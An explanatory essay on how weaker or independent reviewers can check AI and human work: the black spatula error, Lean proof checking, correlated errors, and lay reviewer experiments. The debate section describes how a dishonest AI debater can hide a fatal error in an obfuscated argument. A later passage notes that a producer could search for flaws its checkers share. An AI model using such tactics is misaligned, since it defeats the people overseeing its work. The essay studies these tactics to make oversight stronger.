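# Checking AI plans and outputs with less expert or independent reviewers

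## What it means to have a plan checked by a weaker or outside reviewer

Reviewing a plan means examining it for flaws before anyone acts on it. Journals send papers to referees, software companies have one engineer read another's code, and ethics boards read the protocols of medical trials. The *producer* is the person, team or AI model whose plan or output is under review (also called the generator, executor or proposer in papers on AI). The *reviewer* is a person or model that examines the work and reports whether it is flawed.

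A reviewer need not be more capable than the producer, the person or model whose work is being checked. A *weaker reviewer* would do worse than the producer at the same task. For example, a patient might read a surgeon's plan and ask why it names the left knee. Researchers use *capability gap* to mean the difference in accuracy between two people or two models when each works alone. An *independent reviewer* took no part in the work, and their mistakes and interests are not tied to the producer's. AI safety researchers study both kinds of reviewer because people increasingly have to judge the output of models that outperform them.

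### A flaw anyone could have caught, and one that few could

In October 2024 the journal *Chemosphere* published *From e-waste to living space*, a study of black plastic household goods by Liu, Brandsma and Schreder. They reported finding flame retardants in kitchen utensils, toys and food trays, probably because manufacturers had recycled the plastic from old electronics. They estimated that a person cooking with contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of one retardant, BDE-209. They compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose, an intake unlikely to carry any health risk, which is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. For a 60-kilogram adult, they multiplied 7,000 by 60 and got 42,000 instead of 420,000.

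The answer is 420,000. An intake that had looked like 83% of the reference dose was 8% of it.

The three authors and the journal's referees missed this error, and newspapers told readers to throw out their spatulas. Joe Schwarcz, a chemist who directs McGill University's Office for Science and Society, had been getting questions from the public about black plastic. In December he published *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?*, which pointed out the error. The authors then published *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* (2024), which corrects the multiplication and replaces the claim that the intake "would approach" the reference dose with a statement that it is an order of magnitude lower.

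Schwarcz is an expert, but he didn't need his expertise to catch this error. It is an *obvious flaw*, meaning one that takes much less knowledge to recognise than the work took to produce. Anyone who has learnt to multiply can check 7,000 times 60, even though measuring BDE-209 in a pasta server requires a laboratory.

A flaw is "obvious" here if spotting it takes little knowledge, but knowledgeable people can still miss it. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *How a simple math error sparked a panic* (2024), finds it easy to see how referees missed the slip among so many zeros. He is harder on the authors, and suspects they didn't recheck the wrong number because it fitted their story so well. The choice of units probably contributed too. Schwarcz remarked that micrograms would have been more usual than nanograms, and in micrograms the calculation is 7 times 60, which few people would get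 wrong by a factor of ten.

The same paper contained a second error, which a lay reader could not have caught: the figure of 34,700 was itself wrong. A second *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (2025) explains that the authors had misinterpreted a formula from an earlier study, whose experiments measured how much retardant passes from black plastic into hot cooking oil. The corrected intake is 7,900 nanograms a day, or about 2% of the reference dose. To catch the error, a reviewer had to know the earlier study, understand what its transfer rate measured, and ask which of the sampled objects anyone would put in hot oil.

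A hidden confound, a third factor that influences both of the things a study compares, is even harder for a reviewer to catch. Suppose a survey found more illness in homes with black plastic utensils. If those homes also tended to keep old televisions, whose casings contain the same flame retardants, the utensils might be harmless. The paper's arithmetic could be correct and its writing clear, so the reviewer would have to think of the televisions without any prompting from the text.

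### Knowledge and independence are different things

A reviewer's knowledge and independence are separate properties, though people who ask for "a fresh pair of eyes" usually conflate them. A reviewer can have either without the other. A co-author rereading a draft knows the subject thoroughly but isn't independent. A trainee commenting on a plan by the manager who decides on promotions is neither knowledgeable nor independent. Engineers in a NASA programme that checks mission software built by other people are both.

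The clearest example of an outside reviewer without technical knowledge is the lay member of an American ethics board, the committee that approves research on human subjects. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires each board to have at least five members, and separate clauses require at least one member whose main concerns are nonscientific and at least one who has no affiliation with the institution and no close relative there. One person can meet both requirements, but a university could also fill the nonscientific seat with its own lawyer and would then still need someone from outside. The board may also invite specialists when it lacks the expertise for a particular study, but they may not vote.

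Expertise and independence can conflict in practice, since the people who know a field best tend to work in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers, calls for auditors who combine deep technical expertise with freedom from commercial and political influence, but acknowledges in a footnote that many experts on the most advanced AI hold equity in the companies that build it. An organisation that requires both may therefore have few reviewers to choose from, which is one practical reason to ask how much a less expert outsider can do.

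### What a reviewer can be independent of

Independence itself comes in three kinds, and a reviewer can easily have one and lack the others.

One form of independence is having separate errors. Two reviewers, or a reviewer and a producer, have *correlated errors* when they make mistakes on the same items more often than they would by chance. Two engineers who learnt from the same faulty textbook will approve each other's faulty bridges in good faith. Two copies of one AI model are an extreme case. Neither has a salary at stake, but a misconception in one is very likely present in the other.

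A reviewer can also have separate interests, and so lose nothing when the work fails. Gelman's explanation of the spatula error is about interests in a broad sense, since even honest people can check a welcome number less carefully than an unwelcome one. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes its remedies for conflicts of interest from older kinds of auditing: public registers of those conflicts, waiting periods before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits, and limits on selling that company other services. These measures deal with money and careers, so they would not help in the case of the two engineers and their textbook.

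The last is having a separate view of the facts. A reviewer who reads only the producer's own summary can check whether it is consistent, but can't learn what it leaves out. Seeing the producer's answer first can also cause *anchoring*, in which a reviewer drifts towards that answer even when they would have answered correctly alone. Someone who works out 7,000 times 60 before looking at the paper is more likely to catch the mistake than someone who looks at "42,000" and asks whether it seems right.

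Software engineers make a similar distinction. NASA's *IV&V Services Overview*, which describes the agency's independent verification and validation programme, uses an engineering standard with technical, managerial and financial independence. Technical independence means that reviewers apply their own expertise to the product, which should help keep their errors separate from the developers'. Financial independence protects the reviewers' interests by putting the review budget outside the developing organisation, although projects may pay for NASA's reviews directly. Managerial independence does some of both, because the reviewers answer to a different organisation and decide for themselves which parts of the software to examine, how and when. The two distinctions match only loosely, because an administrator can arrange a separate budget and manager but would have to measure whether the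 errors are separate.

### From detection to repair

A flaw is removed only if somebody *detects* it, somebody *reports* it to a person who can do something about it, that person *acts*, and the resulting change *repairs* it correctly. The spatula paper had trouble at several of these stages.

Schwarcz may not have been the first to detect the error. According to a reader's comment under Gelman's follow-up post, *How did the press do on that black spatula story* (2024), a YouTuber suspected the error and had emailed the authors by 29 November but got no reply. If the comment is accurate, that email was sent at least a week before Schwarcz's article and nothing came of it. Schwarcz reported the error publicly on 6 December, a Canadian newspaper covered it on the 11th, and the correction was out by the 16th.

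The authors responded by correcting the number and the sentence around it, but they wrote that the error did not affect the paper's overall conclusion, and the lead author told the newspaper that their recommendations remained the same. Gelman objects that this cannot be right, because an equally large error in the other direction would surely have led them to announce a far greater danger. The authors' defence is that they had set out to learn whether the products contained retardants at all, and had added the exposure estimate only for context. Stuart Harrad, a chemist who worked on the earlier hot-oil study, partly supported them, telling Scientific American in *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* that the rest of the findings were plausible. Both sides have a point, because the correction leaves the evidence of contamination intact but removes the basis for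 the urgency that readers took from "more than 80 per cent of the limit".

The first correction was also incomplete. It left the 34,700 figure in place, and *Scientific American* assured its readers that this part of the estimate was still correct. A second correction replaced it in September 2025. The new figure is a median over only four of the nine utensils that the laboratory analysed. The authors left out two peelers that would not touch hot oil and three utensils in which BDE-209 was too low to quantify, and they describe the result as a worst case. Counting those five as zero makes the median over all nine zero. Gelman found that many fewer news outlets covered the error than had covered the original scare.

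Bank regulators include one of these later stages in their description of a good reviewer. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued in April 2026, covers the statistical models banks use but not generative AI. It says "effective challenge" requires people with enough expertise, enough independence, and the organisational standing to bring about a change. Standing matters because a knowledgeable, independent reviewer can find flaws without getting any of them fixed if nobody has to respond. In some well-documented disasters, managers heard a correct warning and went ahead anyway.

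Three measures distinguish these matters. *Recall* is the share of flawed work that the reviewer flags. The *false-rejection rate* is the share of sound work that the reviewer wrongly flags. *Uptake* is the share of the reviewer's objections that lead the producer or decision-maker to change something. The table shows a review of 100 hypothetical plans, 20 of them flawed, in which the reviewer raises one objection to each flagged plan.

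| | Flawed plans | Sound plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans submitted | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Reviewer objects | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Producer changes something | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Change removes the flaw | 5 | – | 5 |

Recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false-rejection rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Uptake is 10 out of 20, or 50%. The reviewer caught most of the flaws, but the review led to fixes for only a quarter of them and to unnecessary changes in three sound plans. Recall means little without the false-rejection rate, since a reviewer who objects to everything has perfect recall. Uptake is also limited because it counts any change, so the first *Chemosphere* correction would count as a success.

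Organisations can also divide the reviewer's work. In some arrangements, a *critic* states objections, and a *judge* reads them and gives the verdict. In *red-teaming*, an organisation assigns people or models to search for ways a plan or system can fail, and others decide how to respond.

*The Top 100 Things I'd Do* (Anspach, 1996), a humorous list of resolutions for a film villain who wants to survive, covers most of this in its twelfth rule. One of the villain's advisers will be an average five-year-old child, and "any flaws in my plan that he is able to spot will be corrected". The rule appoints a very weak reviewer and promises to correct every flaw he finds, before anybody knows what he will object to. Most real review arrangements lack such a promise. Other rules on the list cover the remaining stages. The villain will not kill messengers who bring bad news, which protects reporting,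 and he will not go ahead with a mad scheme until he has an answer that satisfies his advisers. He also plans a presentation simple enough for the child to follow. A weak reviewer needs something similar, because nobody can object to a plan they cannot read.

### Why the question has become pressing

AI models now produce more work, and harder work, than experts can inspect. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes AI agents that make hypotheses and candidate solutions easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. It argues that this gap is widening in most disciplines. Thang Luong, who led the company's work on a system for writing mathematical proofs, expects "proof indigestion", with results arriving faster than people can review them. Vivek Natarajan, who works on an agent that proposes scientific hypotheses, points out that one invented claim on page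 10 can invalidate a whole document. Catching such an error can take a scientist with deep expertise, according to Google DeepMind, and those scientists have the least time to spare.

Mathematics partly avoids this problem. When a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can verify every step, even though the checking program could never have found the proof. No such program exists for a drug candidate or a business plan, so somebody has to read it, and increasingly the reader will be a person who knows less than the producer, or another model. The Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort named after the *Chemosphere* error, is testing models as reviewers. Its members run published papers through language models to see how many mistakes the models can find, and ask human experts to check whether the mistakes are real.

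## Why a weaker reviewer can find flaws, and how much a second one adds

People can check work they couldn't have produced when checking it is easier than producing it. In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons asked readers of *The Principles of Science* which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799, and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. The answer is 89,681 and 96,079. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm it in a few minutes, without any idea of how to find it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a larger example, the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check the two primes in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and internet security depends on that difference.

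A counterexample to a general claim can be just as easy to check. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that nobody could make a fifth power by adding fewer than five fifth powers. The conjecture stood for almost two centuries, until L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin ran a computer search in 1966 and found this:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides come to 61,917,364,224. A proof of Euler's claim would have had to cover infinitely many cases, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim.

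"This plan is sound" is also a general claim, since it covers every step of the plan and every condition the plan might meet. A reviewer who could never prove the claim can still refute it with one good objection. The alignment researcher Jan Leike applies this idea to software in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a language model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real.

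This advantage applies only to finding flaws, and a weak reviewer who finds none has shown very little. Many claims also have no short check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted only 78 counterexamples among the results. Even a disproof can be long. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points can lie exactly one unit apart. The conjecture concerned how fast that number grows with *n*, so no single arrangement of points could refute it.

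### A checker that could never have found the proof

The formal language Lean makes long proofs checkable by breaking them into steps small enough for a program to follow. The author writes the theorem as a precise statement and the proof as an object that has to match it. For example, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A small program called the *kernel* uses a fixed list of rules to check each piece of the object, including that every function receives the kind of input it requires. The kernel accepts the proof if all the pieces fit. It doesn't have to search for a proof or have any mathematical insight.

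The kernel also doesn't depend on the producer's honesty. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026) stresses that the kernel must reject bad proofs without help from Lean's other components, because an attacker could bypass them.

A checker can need much less expertise than the producer, as OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows. Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991. Roughly, it holds that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time, so it is usually much less concentrated than at its peak. An OpenAI model proved this in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and the company had a Lean version the next day. *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* (2026) explains the argument for specialists. One step constructs a matrix that must satisfy several conditions at every point in space and time. The main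 part of the matrix vanishes in places, so the proof adds a tiny second term that keeps one crucial entry positive there. A human reader needs advanced training in analysis to see why this works, but Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proof, applies the same rules that it would apply to a proof that 2 + 2 = 4.

The kernel can accept a proof that nobody understands. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) gives an example from the earlier release, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. The proof had a Lean certificate when apparently no human had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had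 worked towards the conjecture for years, wrote that the paper "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it does not check whether that statement is the one the author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

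That slip would be discovered, because the statement is false and nobody could prove it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can be proved. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstatement exploits the fact that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero. Lean evaluates (3 + 3) − 20 as 0, as if the two were equal, so the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. Of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested, the solution was correct for only one.

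So a person still has to read the statement, and some statements take far more work to check than others. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's theorem on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for tricks. Xena, by contrast, describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Sometimes the mismatch is easy to see. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

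An independent second version of the statement can help. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a formalisation concerning the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow certain computations must be, and *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) mentions a separate Lean argument that relates the two. Proving that two independently written versions are equivalent rules out a slip in only one of them, but not a misreading that both teams share.

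The written proof may also differ from the one that the kernel checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is correct, the theorem is true either way, but a mathematician who learns the method from the written version might learn a mistake. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) has such a gap by design. It uses Lean to certify a central statement by whatever route was convenient, and it takes 16 or 17 results from the literature as given, depending on the dimension, so somebody has to check those too.

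### When checking is the harder job

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that people have drawn too much from puzzles like factoring. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, are very hard to solve. But NP includes only problems with easy checks by definition, so this belief doesn't apply to problems outside the class. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy to do, since a program that just prints "hello" halts. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts.

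A reviewer can mostly avoid the difficulty in this example because they only have to judge the program in front of them. If they can't tell whether it halts, they can send it back and ask for a simpler one. This works as long as the producer can supply a more readable version and the reviewer can accept rejecting some sound work.

Easy checking doesn't help with properties that the reviewer never thinks to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Instagram as an example of easy checking, because engineers need years to write such a website but anybody can quickly see whether it works. But a working site can still expose its users' passwords, and an ordinary visitor wouldn't be able to tell. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth expects that close research into almost any product in his house would turn up defects he missed as a buyer. He traces much of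 his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to whether checking is generally easy, because if it is, people can safely delegate work they don't understand.

One product can have some properties that are easy to check and others that are not, so ease of checking should be judged for each property separately. In the spatula paper, the multiplication was easy to check, but the use of a formula from an earlier study was not.

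### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

Leike's point about bugs assumes that someone, or some model, can find the flaw and show it to the reviewer. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a way for a dishonest producer to prevent this. They had been testing *debate*, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. In their tests, people played the debaters. One debater breaks an argument into steps, the other picks the step that looks wrong, and they do the same with that step until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that debaters have to narrow the dispute this way because an argument written out entirely in steps that a human can judge may be too long even for an AI system to produce.

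Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often make an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no fix for this problem.

The standard example uses a number that is the product of two enormous primes. Fast tests can show both debaters that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides all the candidates for its smallest factor into 100 ranges, and asserts of each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that exactly one of these assertions is false but would have to factor the number to say which. A guess has a 1% chance of being right, and if the dishonest debater splits the chosen range into 100 again, the chance of guessing correctly both times is 1 in 10,000.

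In this toy case, the honest debater could show the judge the fast test. The problem becomes serious when a debater knows the right answer but has no short way to show that it's right. The judge can't side with a debater merely for insisting that an argument has a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say that about any long argument, including a sound one.

Obfuscation works against reviewers who can check only a few steps. Lean's kernel doesn't have this difficulty because it checks every step. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and the Xena post describes compiling all of them, which required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores.

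*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution in which the second debater no longer has to find the false step. A *prover* breaks the claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then disputes one of those probabilities, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the 100 assertions a probability of 99%. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't show that any one of these probabilities is wrong. Together, they imply that about one assertion is false, which undermines the claim that the number is prime. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

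The most demanding assumption is *stability*, which requires that the conclusion of an honest argument not change when the probabilities of its subclaims shift slightly. A long chain of reasoning in which every link must hold doesn't meet this condition. With 100 independent links, lowering each from certainty to 99% reduces the probability that they all hold to about 37%. An honest prover therefore needs an argument with some redundancy, and some true claims may not have one. The theory also assumes that a person answers the smallest questions correctly. It proves only that good strategies exist, so researchers would still have to find out whether training leads AI systems to adopt them.

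### What a second reviewer adds

If one reviewer might miss a flaw, the natural remedy is to add another. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 40% of flaws. If their errors are independent, the second misses 40% of whatever got past the first, so both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If their errors are correlated, more gets through. Writing *m* for the miss rate and *r* for the correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for reviewers who always miss the same flaws:

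share missed by both = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

If the reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss a flaw is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28%. Adding the second reviewer then raises recall from 60% to 72%, which is half the gain from an independent reviewer, who would raise it to 84%.

A weaker reviewer can be worth as much as a strong one if they miss flaws independently of the first reviewer. An outsider who catches 30% of flaws, half as many as the correlated colleague, also brings the share missed by both reviewers down to 28%, because the first reviewer misses 40%, the outsider misses 70%, and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

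Correlation can also limit what any number of reviewers can achieve. For instance, the correlation would be 0.5 if a quarter of the flaws were invisible to everyone with a certain training and each reviewer with that training independently missed a fifth of the rest. Two such reviewers would together miss 28% of the flaws. A third would reduce that only to 25.6%, and adding more could not bring it below 25%.

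In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether people working separately make independent errors. Some engineers had proposed running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote, on the theory that the programs would rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, all from the same specification. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran the programs on a million more inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

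Each program was very good on its own, and six never failed. But 1,255 inputs made at least two programs fail, and two of those inputs made eight fail. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 inputs would have made two or more fail, a tenth as many.

A second program would still have been valuable. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and that a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. If failures had been independent, the pair would have failed together on about 0.4, so assuming independence would have understated the risk about thirtyfold. In a later analysis with Susan Brilliant, they found that some students had made equivalent mistakes, but also that apparently different mistakes had caused failures on the same inputs. Keeping the students apart does not prevent the second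 kind of shared failure, because some inputs are harder for everyone. Researchers have since found that different AI models also share errors more often than chance would predict.

A newer example comes from Lean itself. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple sequence of whole numbers. Lean's official kernel accepted it because a bug left out a necessary check. A second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language, included that check, but the week-old version in use also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. The relevant part of a third checker, lean4lean, was copied from the official design and had the same bug. According to de Moura, a later search with a specialised AI model found several more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught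 all of them.

So the separately written checker was a much better second reviewer than the copy. It failed on a proof that happened to fit the gaps in both kernels, and Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's bug. Knight and Leveson chose their inputs at random, but a producer that searches for work its reviewers will accept may find the few places where the reviewers' errors overlap, even if the average overlap is small.

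### Estimating how many flaws remain

Two reviewers who work separately can also estimate how many flaws neither of them found. Ecologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Say the first reviewer finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a recall of 60%. If 12 flaws are 60% of the total, there are 20 in all. The two lists contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain unfound. The estimate is rough with numbers this small, and an overlap of 5 instead of 6 would have suggested 24 flaws.

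Correlated errors make the estimate too low, because reviewers who notice the same things have a larger overlap, and a larger overlap raises the method's estimate of their recall. Suppose there are 100 flaws and the reviewers from before each miss 40%, with a correlation of 0.5. Each finds 60, and they have 48 in common, so the estimated total is 60 × 60 ÷ 48, or 75. Together they have found 72, so they would conclude that 3 flaws remain when there are 28. If a quarter of the flaws are invisible to both reviewers, the estimate is correct for the 75 visible ones but omits the rest.

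### Repairs minus damage

Finding more flaws doesn't guarantee better work, because reviewers also object to things that were fine. Suppose 70 of 100 plans are sound, the reviewer wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, and the producer acts on 80% of objections. Suppose also that the resulting changes repair a flawed plan 60% of the time and spoil a sound one 90% of the time.

A reviewer with a recall of 50% flags 15 of the 30 flawed plans. The producer changes 12 of them and repairs 7.2. The reviewer also flags 7 sound plans, of which the producer changes 5.6 and spoils about 5. The result is a net gain of about 2 sound plans per 100. With a recall of 30%, the repairs fall to 4.3 while the damage stays the same, for a net loss of about 1. The review breaks even at a recall of 35%.

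A second reviewer can make this better or worse, depending on how the organisation combines the two verdicts. The last two rows of the table assume two reviewers who each have a recall of 50% and a false-rejection rate of 10%, and who miss flaws and make false rejections independently of each other.

| Arrangement | Recall | False rejections | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change per 100 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
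| One reviewer | 50% | 10% | 7.2 | 5.0 | +2.2 |
| One weaker reviewer | 30% | 10% | 4.3 | 5.0 | −0.7 |
| Two reviewers, either can object | 75% | 19% | 10.8 | 9.6 | +1.2 |
| Two reviewers, both must object | 25% | 1% | 3.6 | 0.5 | +3.1 |

Requiring both reviewers to object gives the best overall result, even though it catches the fewest flaws. Using a single reviewer comes second, and letting either of two reviewers object comes last, despite catching the most flaws. This ranking depends on counting spoiling a sound plan as exactly as bad as leaving a flawed one unrepaired. For a bridge or a drug trial, where a missed flaw could kill people and a needless change mostly costs money, it would make sense to let either reviewer object.

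Better producers make the reviewer's job harder. If 90 of the 100 plans are already sound, the reviewer with 50% recall repairs 2.4 plans and spoils 6.5, turning a gain of about 2 into a loss of about 4. The same reviewer now has fewer flaws to find and more sound plans to damage. These rates are invented, but researchers have measured real ones for AI models that revise their answers after a review.

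If the producer accepts valid and mistaken objections equally often, changing the uptake rate changes the size of the net effect but can't turn a loss into a gain. But if the producer can often tell them apart, acting on 80% of the valid objections and only 20% of the mistaken ones, even the reviewer with 30% recall produces a gain of about 3 plans per 100.

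## Experiments with non-expert people as reviewers

Recall is the share of flawed work that a reviewer flags, and measuring it requires work with known flaws. The flaws in real plans are rarely known in advance, so researchers who study non-expert reviewers have mostly used substitute measures. Some ask senior colleagues to grade the reviews, while others give people questions with known answers and count how many they get right.

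### Novice referees at a machine-learning conference

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received about 5,000 papers in 2020 and had more than 3,000 referees. Experienced referees are scarce at that scale, so *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested whether students could help.

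The experimenters recruited master's students and junior PhD students, nearly all from five leading American universities, and gave each one an unpublished paper to review as a trial. Of the 187 students, 134 handed in a review. Most of the papers' authors rated the reviews of their work, and the experimenters or an outside expert read every review. The experimenters then invited the 52 students whose reviews had impressed every evaluator, and all 52 accepted.

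Each novice then refereed three real submissions, as a fourth referee alongside three ordinary ones. A senior researcher was available to answer questions, and the organisers sent examples and extra reminders. Many first drafts of the reviews discussed the authors instead of the paper, so the organisers asked the novices to fix this. Mentoring all 52 novices took about half the time of one meta-reviewer, a senior researcher who oversees the refereeing of about 20 papers.

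The meta-reviewers graded reviews from 1 to 3 without knowing who the novices were. The novices averaged 2.26, compared with 2.08 for the 3,012 ordinary referees. Ordinary referees from the same five universities averaged 2.11, so the novices' affiliation doesn't explain the gap. The novices also wrote reviews that were two-thirds longer, and they more often revised their reviews after reading the authors' reply (61% of cases against 43%).

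All 52 novices went through both the selection and the mentoring, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It does suggest that credentials would have been a poor way to choose reviewers. Only 13% of the 134 students met ICML's publishing and reviewing requirements for volunteers, compared with 12% of the 52 selected by evaluators who hadn't seen these records.

Other factors could explain the novices' grades. They had three papers each, while ordinary referees averaged 5.4, and the papers matched their interests better. They may also have worked unusually hard because it was their first time reviewing. Nobody had defined "quality" for the meta-reviewers, so some may have rewarded length.

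More importantly, a grade for quality doesn't measure what share of a paper's flaws a reviewer catches. Several authors in the trial said that students had found errors in their papers, but nobody counted the errors that the students missed. Doctoral students in machine learning are also far from laypeople. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that, rather than replacing experienced referees, juniors might check technical details such as proofs while senior researchers judge a paper's importance.

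### Laypeople predicting which findings will replicate

Replication studies provide something closer to an answer key. Researchers repeat a published experiment with new participants and see whether they get the same result. A true finding can fail to replicate, but a reviewer who could predict the failures would still be useful.

In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a psychology PhD to predict whether each of 27 studies would replicate. Of these studies, 14 had replicated and 13 had not. They recruited the participants on social media, among first-year psychology students and on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read a short, plain-language description of every study and gave a confidence rating with each prediction.

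Participants who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for always answering "yes". A second group also saw a statistical measure of how strong the original evidence was, with a verbal label such as "moderate evidence", and was right 67% of the time. This extra information took no training in psychology to use, and it added about as much accuracy as the first group's own judgment had added over always answering "yes".

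Experts do somewhat better than laypeople. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers forecast whether 103 findings would replicate. Their survey answers were right 66% of the time, and prediction markets, in which they bet on the outcomes, were right 73% of the time. The comparison with laypeople is rough because these were not the same 27 studies.

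The 59% average hides a more useful pattern. The team's own synopsis, Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, sorts the studies by how confident the whole crowd was:

| Crowd's view | Studies | Replicated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad agreement that it would replicate | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Divided | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Broad agreement that it would fail | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If a journal had treated this crowd as a reviewer and counted an objection only when nearly everyone doubted the study, it would have flagged 4 of the 13 failures (31% recall) and none of the 14 successes. The sample is very small, but a reviewer like that would be worth having because it costs little and doesn't waste anyone's time with mistaken objections. Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou recommend a similar use in a Social Science Space interview, *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?* (2020). They would treat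 lay doubt as a red flag that calls for stronger evidence, but they stress that common sense can't replace the evidence.

Writing those plain descriptions took expertise, though. In *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022) instead showed 405 Mechanical Turk workers the abstracts and method sections of 89 psychology papers, exactly as published, and collected about 50 responses per paper. The workers seem to have read carefully, since 92% of responses gave the correct number of participants in the experiment.

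The crowd's forecasts were nearly useless. The average forecast was above 50% for all 89 papers, but only 36 replicated. As a reviewer, the crowd would have approved every paper and caught none of those that failed to replicate, a recall of zero. Papers with higher forecasts were also no more likely to replicate.

Wang and colleagues used different papers and left out the results sections, so plain language may not explain the whole difference. I still expect it to matter, because an expert who reduces a paper to its question, method and finding has already decided what a reader needs to look at, and so may have done part of the reviewing.

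Discussion may help too. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, had groups of beginners and groups of experienced reviewers judge whether claims from papers not yet peer reviewed would replicate. Participants gave an estimate, discussed it with their group and then estimated again. On the 29 claims with a sufficiently powerful replication, the beginners classified 69% correctly and the experienced reviewers 61%. The gap is only two or three claims and is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that the beginners were better, but there is no sign that they were worse.

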